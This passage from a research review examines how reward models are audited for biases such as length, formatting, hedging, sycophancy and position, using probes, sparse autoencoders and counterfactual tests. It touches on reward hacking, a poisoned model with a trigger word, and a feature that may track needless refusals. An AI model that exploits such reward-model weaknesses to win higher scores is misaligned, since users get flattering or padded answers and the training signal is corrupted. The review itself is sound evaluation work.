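Fifty pairs is a small sample, and keeping only those on which the reward model disagreed with people makes it smaller. If the model agreed with people on three-quarters of the pairs, about a dozen would remain. He and colleagues illustrate each mechanism with a rewritten sentence, but unlike Wang and colleagues, who do so for their candidates, they don't report an average effect on the score with a confidence interval. The six mechanisms are therefore better treated as hypotheses about RM-Mistral-7B than as entries for an answer key.

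The search was also less open than the description "without predefined bias categories" suggests. GPT-4o wrote the explanations used to train the explainer, and its instructions listed unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts. At least three of the six mechanisms (padding, polished wording and firm wording) closely match items on that list. About a fifth of the training examples came from datasets built to display known biases, including the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The explainer may well have detected these behaviours in the scores, but the experiment can't rule out that it was repeating what it had learned in training.

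As a further test, He and colleagues used the discovered mechanisms to repair the reward models. They inserted a mechanism into the rejected response of a human-labelled pair, checked that the chosen response was still better, and fine-tuned on the result mixed with ordinary preference data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same reward model on an equal amount of ordinary data alone. These are the percentages on two benchmarks of superficial or misleading responses:

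| Reward model | RewardHackBench: unmodified | Ordinary data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: unmodified | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The comparison with ordinary data shows that more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench was unrelated to the discovered mechanisms. The targeted data added another 2.5 to 3.1 points for the two older models and 0.4 for the Skywork model. On JudgeBiasBench, it added 4.4 and 5.3 points for the older models and almost nothing for Skywork. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, stayed within two points of the unmodified models.

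The gains for the older models suggest that the mechanisms describe real weaknesses, but not that the explainer was needed to find them. Someone could have listed padding, prestige language and overconfidence from general knowledge, built the same kind of training data and perhaps achieved the same gains. Fine-tuning on data built from a guessed list would show whether the gains are the same.

The explainer can only describe differences that the two responses already show. It lacks the rounds of mutation that let Wang and colleagues' search reach attributes absent from both responses. Once trained, however, it can explain a new pair without a fresh set of rewrites, so it suits an auditor who wants to know why a reward model made a particular mistake.

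### Scoring every one-word answer

All of these searches depend on a language model to suggest or choose attributes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoid this by scoring every possible single-token response. They had ten open reward models score each token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Nobody has to guess what to look for, because the search is exhaustive, but it covers only a tiny part of the space of possible responses.

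Two models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" first and the obscure coinage "sonder" near the top, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, including "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other.

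Most nouns are odd answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever", so a low score for a group of people does not by itself show bias. Two further results make the low scores more worrying. Christian and colleagues compared the models with a website where more than 12,000 users had ranked thousands of people, things and concepts by comparing them in pairs. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th across the reward models. The users were not a representative sample and could see pictures, but neither fact is likely to explain a gap of that size. In a separate search for short sequences, "Jews" also appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" version of the question. This fits the researchers' explanation that the reward models have learned to penalise such words whichever question is asked, perhaps because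 the words appear so often in the rejected examples of safety training.

Their claim that reward models overvalue common words is less secure, because the effect depends heavily on the question. When the question was about the "best" thing ever, more frequent words had significantly higher scores in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers controlled for whether words were positive or negative. When it was about the "worst" thing, the effect was significant in seven models before this control and eight after it.

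An exhaustive search of single tokens would miss almost every bias described so far, because one token cannot be long, well formatted, hedged or sycophantic. It is also unclear how much a reward model's response to a single token affects training on full answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimization method that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. They found ungrammatical strings with very high rewards, but the method needs gradients from inside the model, so it isn't a purely behavioural audit.

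Still, the results are easy to reproduce and compare across models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the same exhaustive search to reward models from controlled training runs. Christian and colleagues tested an earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, but not the newer Skywork-Llama-8B. Running the search on the newer model would take only about 128,000 very short evaluations per question and would show whether the low scores for identity groups persist.

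## Locating a named bias inside a reward model

Once someone has named a bias, researchers can use interpretability methods to look for where the reward model represents it. These methods start from examples with and without the attribute, so success confirms a known bias and doesn't count as rediscovery. They still help test audits, because they show whether a bias in the answer key corresponds to anything an interpretability audit could find.

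### Finding a direction and deleting it

Fein and colleagues build their linear probes from the activations h at the last token of the text, in the final layer, just before the step that outputs the score. The probe is the difference between the averages with and without the attribute, scaled to a length of 1:

p = (mean with − mean without) / |mean with − mean without|.

To delete the direction from a new response, they subtract the part of its activations that lies along p:

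h_new = h − (p · h) p.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) for long answers and (1, 1) for short answers, and the score is the first number plus twice the second. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8).

| Response | Activations | p · h | Score | Activations after deletion | New score |
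|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (1, 3) | 3 | 7 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Long and wrong | (5, 2.5) | 5 | 10 | (2, −1.5) | −1 |

The long, wrong answer wins before the deletion and loses after it.

The score in a standard reward model is a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights in this example are w = (1, 2). Deleting p lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p), which here is 2.2 times p · h. Deleting p can change a ranking only if the responses differ along p and w · p is not zero. A probe can therefore separate long answers from short ones perfectly without revealing any bias, because w · p may be close to zero.

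### What the deletions changed

The old DeBERTa model showed the largest effect. Fein and colleagues built a length direction from concise and verbose solutions to school mathematics problems, deleted it, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. The pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Accuracy on the benchmark, averaged over all five reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

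That average is not very informative about DeBERTa, whose accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Most questions in RewardBench 2 offer four candidates, so the model was close to guessing before the deletion and had almost no accuracy to lose. The newer models are a better test of whether deletion does damage, and the largest loss among them was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

For all four newer models, the same deletion slightly increased the correlation between score and length, from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B, for example. Fein and colleagues expected this, because these models penalize padded mathematics solutions, and deleting a penalty raises the scores of long responses. But the models already scored longer responses higher in RewardBench 2, so by that measure the deletion made the bias worse. The direction seems to capture padding,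 which is only one reason a response can be long. For open-ended instructions, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Deleting it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. The direction found for length therefore depends on the examples used to build it.

For Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model with the best-documented biases, the deletions had very uneven effects:

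| Bias | Before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when a correct mathematics solution is padded (points) | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy lost when a correct answer is hedged, average of four question sets (points) | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy gap between first and last option, mathematics, options in a sentence (points) | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong user, mathematics (%) | 51.0 | 46.9 |

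Only the hedging penalty nearly disappears. The original model almost always favoured the plain version of a correct answer. With the penalty deleted, it did so on 65.4% of the MMLU questions it had ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it had ranked wrongly. The activations apparently contained information about the model's own reliability, which the penalty had outweighed.

The direction also seems to cover more than the single phrase that produced it. Deleting it reversed the preferred response in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons across the reward models. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The difference is modest, but it makes it less likely that the reward models penalize only the phrase "I'm not entirely sure".

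Fein and colleagues tested whether a single direction holds all the information about an attribute. They trained a linear classifier on the activations, deleted the direction it used, and trained another. They measured each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. In Skywork-Llama-8B, this chance fell from 0.999 to 0.587 for length and from 0.869 to 0.524 for hedging. Length was easier to detect than hedging, yet deleting its direction recovered only about two points of accuracy on padded solutions. An auditor who reported every attribute that such a classifier can detect would list what the model represents, but many of those attributes might have little effect on the score.

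### Why deleting agreement also removes useful agreement

To find a direction for agreement, the researchers used prompts in which a user suggested an answer, and compared responses that gave that answer with responses that gave a different one. Deleting this direction from Skywork-Llama-8B reduced agreement with a wrong user on mathematics by only about four points. It reduced agreement with a correct user much more. Among questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, the share on which it followed a user who suggested the right answer fell from 50.2% to 29.0%. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, that share fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while agreement with a wrong user rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

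The direction appears to represent whether the response matches the user's suggestion, and to carry little information about whether the suggestion is right. A classifier trained to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a wrong one scored 0.613 on Skywork-Llama-8B, and between 0.491 and 0.771 across the five models. Deleting the direction can make the reward model ignore users' suggestions, but it can't limit that effect to wrong suggestions.

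Fein and colleagues call this a high-complexity bias, in contrast to length, hedging and position. The evidence also fits a simpler description, that the representation is simple but the reward model uses it badly. Their comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the tests weren't equivalent. For length, the classifier had to tell long responses from short ones. The equivalent for agreement would be to tell agreeing responses from disagreeing ones, which might well be easy. The label also doesn't predict very well which biases deletion will remove. Position counts as low-complexity, but most of the position bias in Skywork-Llama-8B survived deletion.

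This supports limiting the answer-key entry to wrong answers that the user suggests. Auditors who used interpretability methods to find an agreement direction would still need to test how the reward model scores wrong suggestions before concluding that they had found this bias.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides up the activations

A probe produces one direction for each set of examples, and everything that differs between the two averages goes into it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate those ingredients. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder stores one vector for each feature and adds them up, in proportion to the features' values, to rebuild the original activations:

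h ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where f_j is the value of feature j and d_j is its vector in the decoder. A typical training loss is

|h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many active features. If the activations at some token decompose into 2 × (a feature for bold markers) + 0.5 × (a feature for recipes), a researcher can set the bold-marker feature to zero and reconstruct the activations from what remains. Training doesn't name the features, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

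### Suppressing ten Markdown features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce the preference for Markdown formatting in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. One was Skywork's first-generation model, an earlier version of Skywork-Llama-8B. They used existing public SAEs trained on the base language model. Each SAE turns 4,096 activation values into 131,072 features.

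The researchers began with 500 pairs of responses, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. GPT-4.1 mini wrote each answer in Markdown and then removed the markup, with instructions to keep the exact wording. The researchers checked the formatting automatically and read 50 pairs by hand. Removing markup changes an answer much less than rewriting it does, so these pairs should have few of the side effects that complicate other counterfactual pairs.

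For each response, they averaged every feature's value over the tokens and calculated how much higher it was in the Markdown version. They then ranked the features by

strength–stability score = average difference / (variability of the difference + a small constant),

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. A feature with an average difference of 0.6 and a variability of 0.2 scores about 3. One with an average difference of 0.8 and a variability of 0.8 scores about 1, so it ranks lower despite responding more strongly. The formula does not use the reward, so it selects features that respond reliably to Markdown, whether or not they affect the score.

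Finally, the researchers set the top ten features to zero at every ordinary token, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of the reward model on them. On *RM-Bench*, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy comparisons and by 1.0 point on the normal ones. The average accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for elaborate answers remains. Some of what remains is probably a preference for length or detail, which *RM-Bench* varies along with Markdown.

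Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3 of the network. This makes sense for features that detect asterisks and heading marks, and some of them respond to little else. But it only shows where the model detects Markdown, and the preference for it could arise in much later layers. The search covered only layers 0 to 9, so it could not have found anything after layer 9.

Sun and colleagues stopped at layer 9 because the SAEs' reconstruction errors are orders of magnitude larger in later layers. The SAEs were trained on the base model's activations, and Sun and colleagues think that fine-tuning it into a reward model mostly changes the later layers, moving them away from what the SAEs learned. This is plausible, but their appendix reports that the reward model's error curves closely match the base model's. If the error also jumps after layer 9 in the base model, fine-tuning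 can't be the main cause. Activations often grow larger in later layers, which would also increase an error measured in absolute terms. Dividing the error by the size of the activations in each model would help to separate these explanations.

Even in the early layers, rebuilding the activations with the SAE changes the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points when nothing is suppressed. The main results include this change because they compare the edited model with the original. An auditor should instead compare the edited model with one whose activations the SAE has rebuilt without suppressing anything.

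Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations without an SAE. On the Skywork model, hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. These results don't show that effective debiasing requires an SAE, as they conclude, because the method they tested subtracts the same vector from every response, even one with no Markdown to remove. Fein and colleagues' projection subtracts only as much as each response contains, and it caused no such drop, though they applied it in the final layer and to other biases. A fair comparison would use projection on the same layers and the same pairs.

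The ten features found in the Skywork model also changed the scores of the other five reward models. In the Tulu reward model from the Allen Institute, suppressing them raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. Ten features selected on the Tulu model had a much milder effect. Reward models built on the same language model seem to share features for Markdown but give them different weights, so a shared feature isn't enough reason for an auditor to copy a bias from one model's answer key to another's.

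### Editing neurons or the final weights

Two other methods start from a list of named attributes. Shinoda and colleagues work with individual neurons and need no SAE. They count five surface features of a response (length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold markers) and find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with each count. They then fix each of these neurons at its median activation, so that these neurons can no longer pass differences in the counts on to the score. The edit changes less than 2% of neurons, mostly in early layers.

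Intervening on the neurons has little effect on the bias. Hard accuracy on *RM-Bench* rose from 45.68% to 47.59% for GRM and fell from 49.82% to 49.04% for FsfairX. Subtracting a thousandth of a point from the reward per character raised hard accuracy to 51.25% for GRM and 59.55% for FsfairX, but somewhat lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons. The neurons track the surface features, but style evidently affects the reward model's score in other ways too.

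Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the final weights w, not the activations. Their method is closely related to Fein and colleagues', because removing a direction from w has the same effect on the score as removing it from the final activations. BiasReducer finds its directions with a small network similar to an SAE, except that the researchers assign one feature to each named attribute in advance. For example, they train the length feature on natural differences in word count and on rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response. Another part of the network absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, which should keep some of the rewriter's side effects out of the named features.

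For a new set of responses, the program then selects which attributes to correct based on how strongly each one varies with the reward and how much its edit would change the scores. It does not need to know which responses people preferred. This method is closer to an audit than the others here because it selects which of the listed biases matter for a given kind of prompt, but it can't report attributes missing from the list.

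Averaged across five reward models, the version that combines several edits improved accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of *RM-Bench*, 18.0 points on a set of human comparisons where style conflicts with preference, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. The first two gains are hard to interpret alone, because a reward model can do well on such comparisons by penalizing style. Sun and colleagues' direct subtraction, for example, reached 81.5% on hard comparisons but ruined the Skywork model. A claim to have removed a style bias therefore also needs results on the easy comparisons.

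### Removing one bias can strengthen another

All these interventions treat a bias as something a researcher can remove separately. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this approach can fail once a policy trains against the corrected reward model. Attributes such as length and confidence are correlated, so if one stops earning reward, optimization may push harder on another. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

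A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose that length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 in the original policy's answers, with a bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of −0.5, because hedges make answers longer. The reward model adds one point per unit of each. Under the idealized form of RLHF with β = 1, the average of each attribute moves by its own reward coefficient minus half the other's:

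| Reward model | Reward per unit of length | Reward per unit of confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length bias removed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1 |

Removing the length bias doubles the increase in confidence, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Some hedges had survived under the original reward model because it rewarded length. An auditor checking the corrected reward model would find no length bias and the same confidence bias as before, and would conclude that the correction had worked.

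Lamparth and colleagues prove that better scores calculated from a fixed set of audit responses cannot solve this problem. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit data but different starting policies. Every score calculated from the audit data is identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each response. After optimization, quality improves in the first case without a shift towards another bias. In the second, quality improves but the policy shifts towards a different bias. In the third, the policy shifts without any gain in quality, and in the fourth, quality falls without a shift. They also prove that an auditor can tell these cases apart by measuring quality and the other biases in the policies' own responses, before and after the correction. In practice, this requires a good measure of quality and only covers biases that the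 auditor thought to track.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the proof. It comes from the training run described earlier, in which a length penalty made a small Llama policy overconfident. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence rose as predicted, but only slightly, and measured sycophancy did not change significantly.

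The penalty also introduced a strong preference for short answers, rather than only removing the existing length bias. It subtracted up to eight points per hundred tokens, a fixed amount that the researchers did not fit to the reward model's actual preference for length. The loss of accuracy may come directly from the policy having less room to work out an answer. A closer test would remove only the measured length bias and then train against the result.

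The evidence is better for the correlations that substitution depends on. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, at least on prompts like these.

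They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. These include Fein and colleagues' work, although the two papers share three authors. Deleting Fein and colleagues' length direction improved best-of-64 results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for AllenAI-Llama-8B. BiasReducer, which appeared later, partly answers the criticism. It evaluates trained policies for quality, verbosity and sycophancy, but its evaluation would not reveal a shift towards overconfidence.

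An answer key can still list length and confidence as separate entries. In the example above, the confidence entry is correct before and after the correction, provided that its counterfactual pairs hold length fixed. In Fein and colleagues' hedging test, the hedged opening is several words longer than the plain one, so a little of the measured penalty could be for length. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would settle this. The person building the key could also delete the length direction and repeat the hedging test. If the penalty stays the same, the two biases are probably separate in the model too.

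Substitution limits how long a key remains valid. After correcting a reward model, its developer should measure every entry again, including those the correction was not meant to affect. Individual entries also don't predict what a policy will learn, because that depends on how the attributes occur together in the policy's own answers.

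## Searching a reward model's internals for biases nobody has named

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a list of attributes, so an auditor could in principle check which of its features raise the score and find a bias nobody had thought of.

The usual search has four steps, and each can fail:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Train an SAE on the reward model's activations, or borrow one trained on the underlying language model | The SAE may lack a feature for the attribute or split it among several |
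| Rank the features by their effect on the score | The ranking covers only the responses examined, and some rankings measure something other than the effect |
| Label the top features by reading text that activates them | A label based on a few examples may be too broad or wrong |
| Test each label by editing responses and scoring them again | The edit may change other features too |

### An early search of a weak model

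In 2024, researchers took all four steps with a preference model (another name for a reward model) of about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers. They ranked the features using the 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data with the largest gap in score between the two responses.

Deleting every feature in turn would have been slow, so they first estimated the effects:

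change in score from deleting feature j ≈ −f_j × (slope of the score with respect to f_j),

where f_j is the feature's value. If the value is 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, deleting the feature should lower the score by about 0.6. The researchers then deleted the 300 features with the largest estimates one at a time and measured the real effects.

Several of the top features pointed to preferences that no developer would want. The model penalized web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know". On one test prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, it scored lower than a joke. The model also gave higher scores to answers that added "Thank you. No problem!" or told the user "You're right".

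The researchers wrote new responses to test these labels, then deleted the features to see whether the difference in score disappeared. The difference usually shrank but did not disappear. Deleting three features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" removed only part of the score advantage of answers with such phrases. The penalty for web addresses was spread over separate features for "https", slashes and ".com", and deleting the top five did not remove it.

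Two of these preferences resemble the biases towards confidence and agreement found in better-studied models. The resemblance is loose, because the tests did not check whether the model would score a user's wrong suggestion above a correct answer. Critics found the features superficial. The researchers replied that the model was weak and its training data inconsistent. On average, the model scored the chosen response only about one point above the rejected one.

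Another objection was that the test sentences were unlike anything in the training data, so the model might score ordinary responses more sensibly. One critic asked whether the SAE was any better than reading high-scoring responses and testing guesses by hand. The researchers had not made that comparison, so the experiment does not show that the SAE helped.

### How the choice of features limits the search

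Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, ranked features by how much more active they were in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, and used SAEs with 16,384 features. Each feature's rank depends on the size of

s = (h_chosen − h_rejected) / (h_chosen + h_rejected + C),

where h is the feature's total activation over all the responses of one kind, and C is the average of h_chosen + h_rejected over all features. The constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. With C = 10, totals of 30 and 10 give 0.4, while totals of 3 and 1 give only 0.14.

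This formula ranks features by how well they separate the two sides of the data, so a high-ranking feature may have little effect on the reward model's score.

GPT-4o then rated the top features for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating. They wanted to remove "spurious patterns that are unrelated to safety" but that still separate chosen responses from rejected ones. An auditor looking for unintended biases would want to examine the discarded features, which would include any the SAE had for length or headings.

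The published features therefore concern topics such as refusals, privacy, stereotypes, insults and cybercrime. There is some evidence that they affect the score. Multiplying one refusal-related feature by five raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points on 20 chat pairs.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the problem of estimating effects by building a new kind of reward model, called SARM. An SAE sits halfway up the language model, and the score is a weighted sum of its features:

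score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where z_j is the value of feature j and w_j is its weight. Feature j contributes exactly w_j × z_j. SARM is not an audit of an existing reward model, but it should be easier to audit than an ordinary one.

SARM is also a sensible place to look for known biases, because it was trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same data to train the reward models that favoured jargon and vagueness. SARM's ten published features have labels such as "calculations and programming", "general advice" and "harmful actions and advice". None of the labels mentions length, formatting, confidence or agreement.

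If a bias doesn't appear among these ten features, that is only weak evidence that the reward model lacks it. In one version of SARM, 144 of the SAE's tens of thousands of features contribute to each score. The researchers chose the ten as illustrations. A complete audit would rank all the features by how much they contribute, on average, to score differences between responses to the same prompt.

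### Labels that may hide a bias

Some of SARM's labels also fit their examples poorly. Of the three sample texts for the feature labeled "calculations and programming", two end with a final answer in a box, as mathematics datasets often require, and the third is a remark about reusable code. The feature could respond to mathematics, to boxed answers or to concluding sentences, and only a response to mathematics would be clearly harmless. The remark about reusable code also appears among the samples for "general advice".

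The samples for "guidance and support" include "Take care!" and an offer of further help. The samples for "ethical considerations" include another offer of help, and one for "general advice" ends with "Happy reading!" These features may partly reward a friendly closing line, like the "Hope this helps!" that Wang and colleagues found with their behavioural search. This is speculation from a handful of samples, but deleting the closing lines and scoring the responses again would be an easy way to check it.

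Two feature labels in *SAFER* seem to be reversed. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature is more active in the chosen responses, which are mostly the safer ones. It more likely responds to refusals or to discussion of harm. Another feature is listed as an unsafe behaviour, although GPT-4o described it as text that avoids harm and promotes respect. In one of its sample pairs, the rejected response refuses to explain how to backstab in a video game. That feature may respond to needless refusals, which a reward model should penalize.

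Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's on 500 random features, and more than 80% matched exactly. But the ratings only measure how relevant a feature is to safety, so two raters can give a feature the same score without agreeing on what it responds to. An auditor who copied these labels into a report could easily get the direction of a preference wrong.

### Features that shift when a ranking flips

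An auditor can also start from cases where the reward model's rankings are inconsistent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes experiments on four reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B. The researchers took pairs that a model ranked correctly and changed them, in ways meant to preserve their substance, until the ranking flipped.

GPT-4o made one set of changes by rewording the parts of each response that most affected the score. For a second set, the researchers added a sentence to the worse response calling it helpful and safe, and a sentence to the better one warning that it might be harmful or misleading. A third set tested a planted flaw, using a trigger word on a model trained with poisoned data.

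They then trained a small classifier to distinguish changed pairs from unchanged ones. These are its accuracies for Skywork-Llama-8B on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data:

| Change | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Added sentences | 68.9% | 93.9% |

The SAE clearly makes the changes easier to detect, but the detected features may not cause the flips. GPT-4o wrote only the reworded pairs, so the classifier may partly recognize GPT-4o's style. Rewordings that left the ranking unchanged would be a good control.

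Suppressing the features that had risen most gave more direct evidence, but had a limited effect. It restored the correct ranking for 29.5% of the reworded pairs and 25.2% of the pairs with added sentences. It also reversed about 15% of the rankings that had been correct without any changes. A correction learned from all the features restored the correct ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences, but only 20.5% of the reworded ones.

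The method selects features by how far they shift, so an auditor would still have to work out what each one means. On the poisoned model, highlighting the words that activated these features pointed to the added sentences and the trigger word, but gave scattered results for rewording.

Even adding sentences does not isolate one bias, because the experiment changes both responses. The reward model may be penalizing a response for calling itself misleading, which is reasonable, or rewarding one for calling itself helpful, which is not. Adding one sentence at a time would separate the two effects.

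### Searching the preference data instead

The most complete search of this kind examines preference data, not a reward model's internals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) convert the two responses in each pair into text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), subtract one embedding from the other, and train an SAE on the differences. They train a separate SAE for each dataset, with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. Larger SAEs mostly produced duplicate features.

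A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Using only this description, a second language model marks which response fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. This check would probably have caught a description that had the feature's direction backwards.

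They then estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in length).

They report the result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often response A wins when it has more of the attribute than when B does, at equal length. The order of the responses is random, so if the response with more of the attribute wins a fraction p of the time, the change is 2p − 1. A change of +19 points therefore means the response with more of the attribute wins 59.5% of the time.

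The seven datasets come from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic (HH-RLHF), Reddit votes, two projects that collected conversations about values (PRISM and Community Alignment), a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture behind the Tulu 3 language models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the preferences they found:

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate (points) |
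|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
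| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |

The search recovered the preference for formatting without anyone naming it in advance, and it found a dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF. Preferences depended heavily on the dataset. Reddit users favoured definitive answers, while people discussing contentious topics in PRISM disliked definitive opinions. Community Alignment showed a strong preference for bullet points, but about 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs.

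One less familiar result was a 34-point penalty in Community Alignment for mentioning environmental sustainability. In the sample pairs, the rejected answers bring it up where it isn't relevant, for example in reply to a request for a formal outfit. People may have disliked the irrelevance rather than the subject, but a reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize the subject itself, even when a user asks about it. An auditor could test this with counterfactual pairs on prompts about the environment.

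Movva and colleagues checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which the SAE never saw. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with about a third for four randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside machine-learning researchers also read 47 features that predicted preferences. By majority, they rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

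The researchers also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, in which a language model reads pairs and proposes principles directly. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features per method, 43 from the SAE and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted people's choices. The language model's proposals did not include the preference for Markdown in Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known biases. This is good evidence that the SAE can find features that a language model does not find by reading the same data.

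The search can still miss some biases. It could not find a preference for length because the researchers controlled for length in advance. The SAE's input also includes only the responses. Agreement with a user's mistake is harder to recognize without knowing what the user said, although a phrase such as "you're right" may reveal it. Adding the prompt's embedding did not consistently improve predictions of which response people would choose, but that average result is weak evidence about agreement in particular.

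### From the data to a reward model

A reward model can learn a bias from its training data. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Chatbot Arena, where people often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. Its accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* was 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while performance on other skills changed by no more than the margin of error.

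This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between data and scores, because only the labels changed. But reversing a label removes an example against refusal and adds one in favour of it, so the new examples also contributed to the difference. Deleting the 1,000 pairs would isolate the effect of the original labels.

But a preference in the data doesn't show that a particular reward model shares it, because the regression considers one feature at a time and controls only for length, while a reward model can use everything in the text. List structure, for example, was strongly imbalanced in the Skywork labels but led to little disagreement with people.

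The data can also fail to reveal a bias the reward model has. The SAE features achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on HH-RLHF, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena, so much of what the HH-RLHF model learned is missing from the list. If an attribute never differs between the two responses in a pair, the labels contain no direct evidence about it, and any preference must come from the underlying language model or from how the reward model generalizes. Triple spacing is probably an example, since ordinary responses hardly ever contain it.

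Mixing datasets makes a reward model's biases even harder to predict. Chatbot Arena's labels penalize refusals, while HH-RLHF's penalize answers that go along with violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on both might learn either preference, depending on the prompts and the proportion of each dataset.

### Which known biases these searches recovered

Searches inside reward models have recovered much less than the search of preference data:

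| Known bias | Inside a reward model | In preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not among the published features | Excluded by the control for length |
| Formatting | No clear label, though boxed answers in SARM deserve a test | Recovered in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment |
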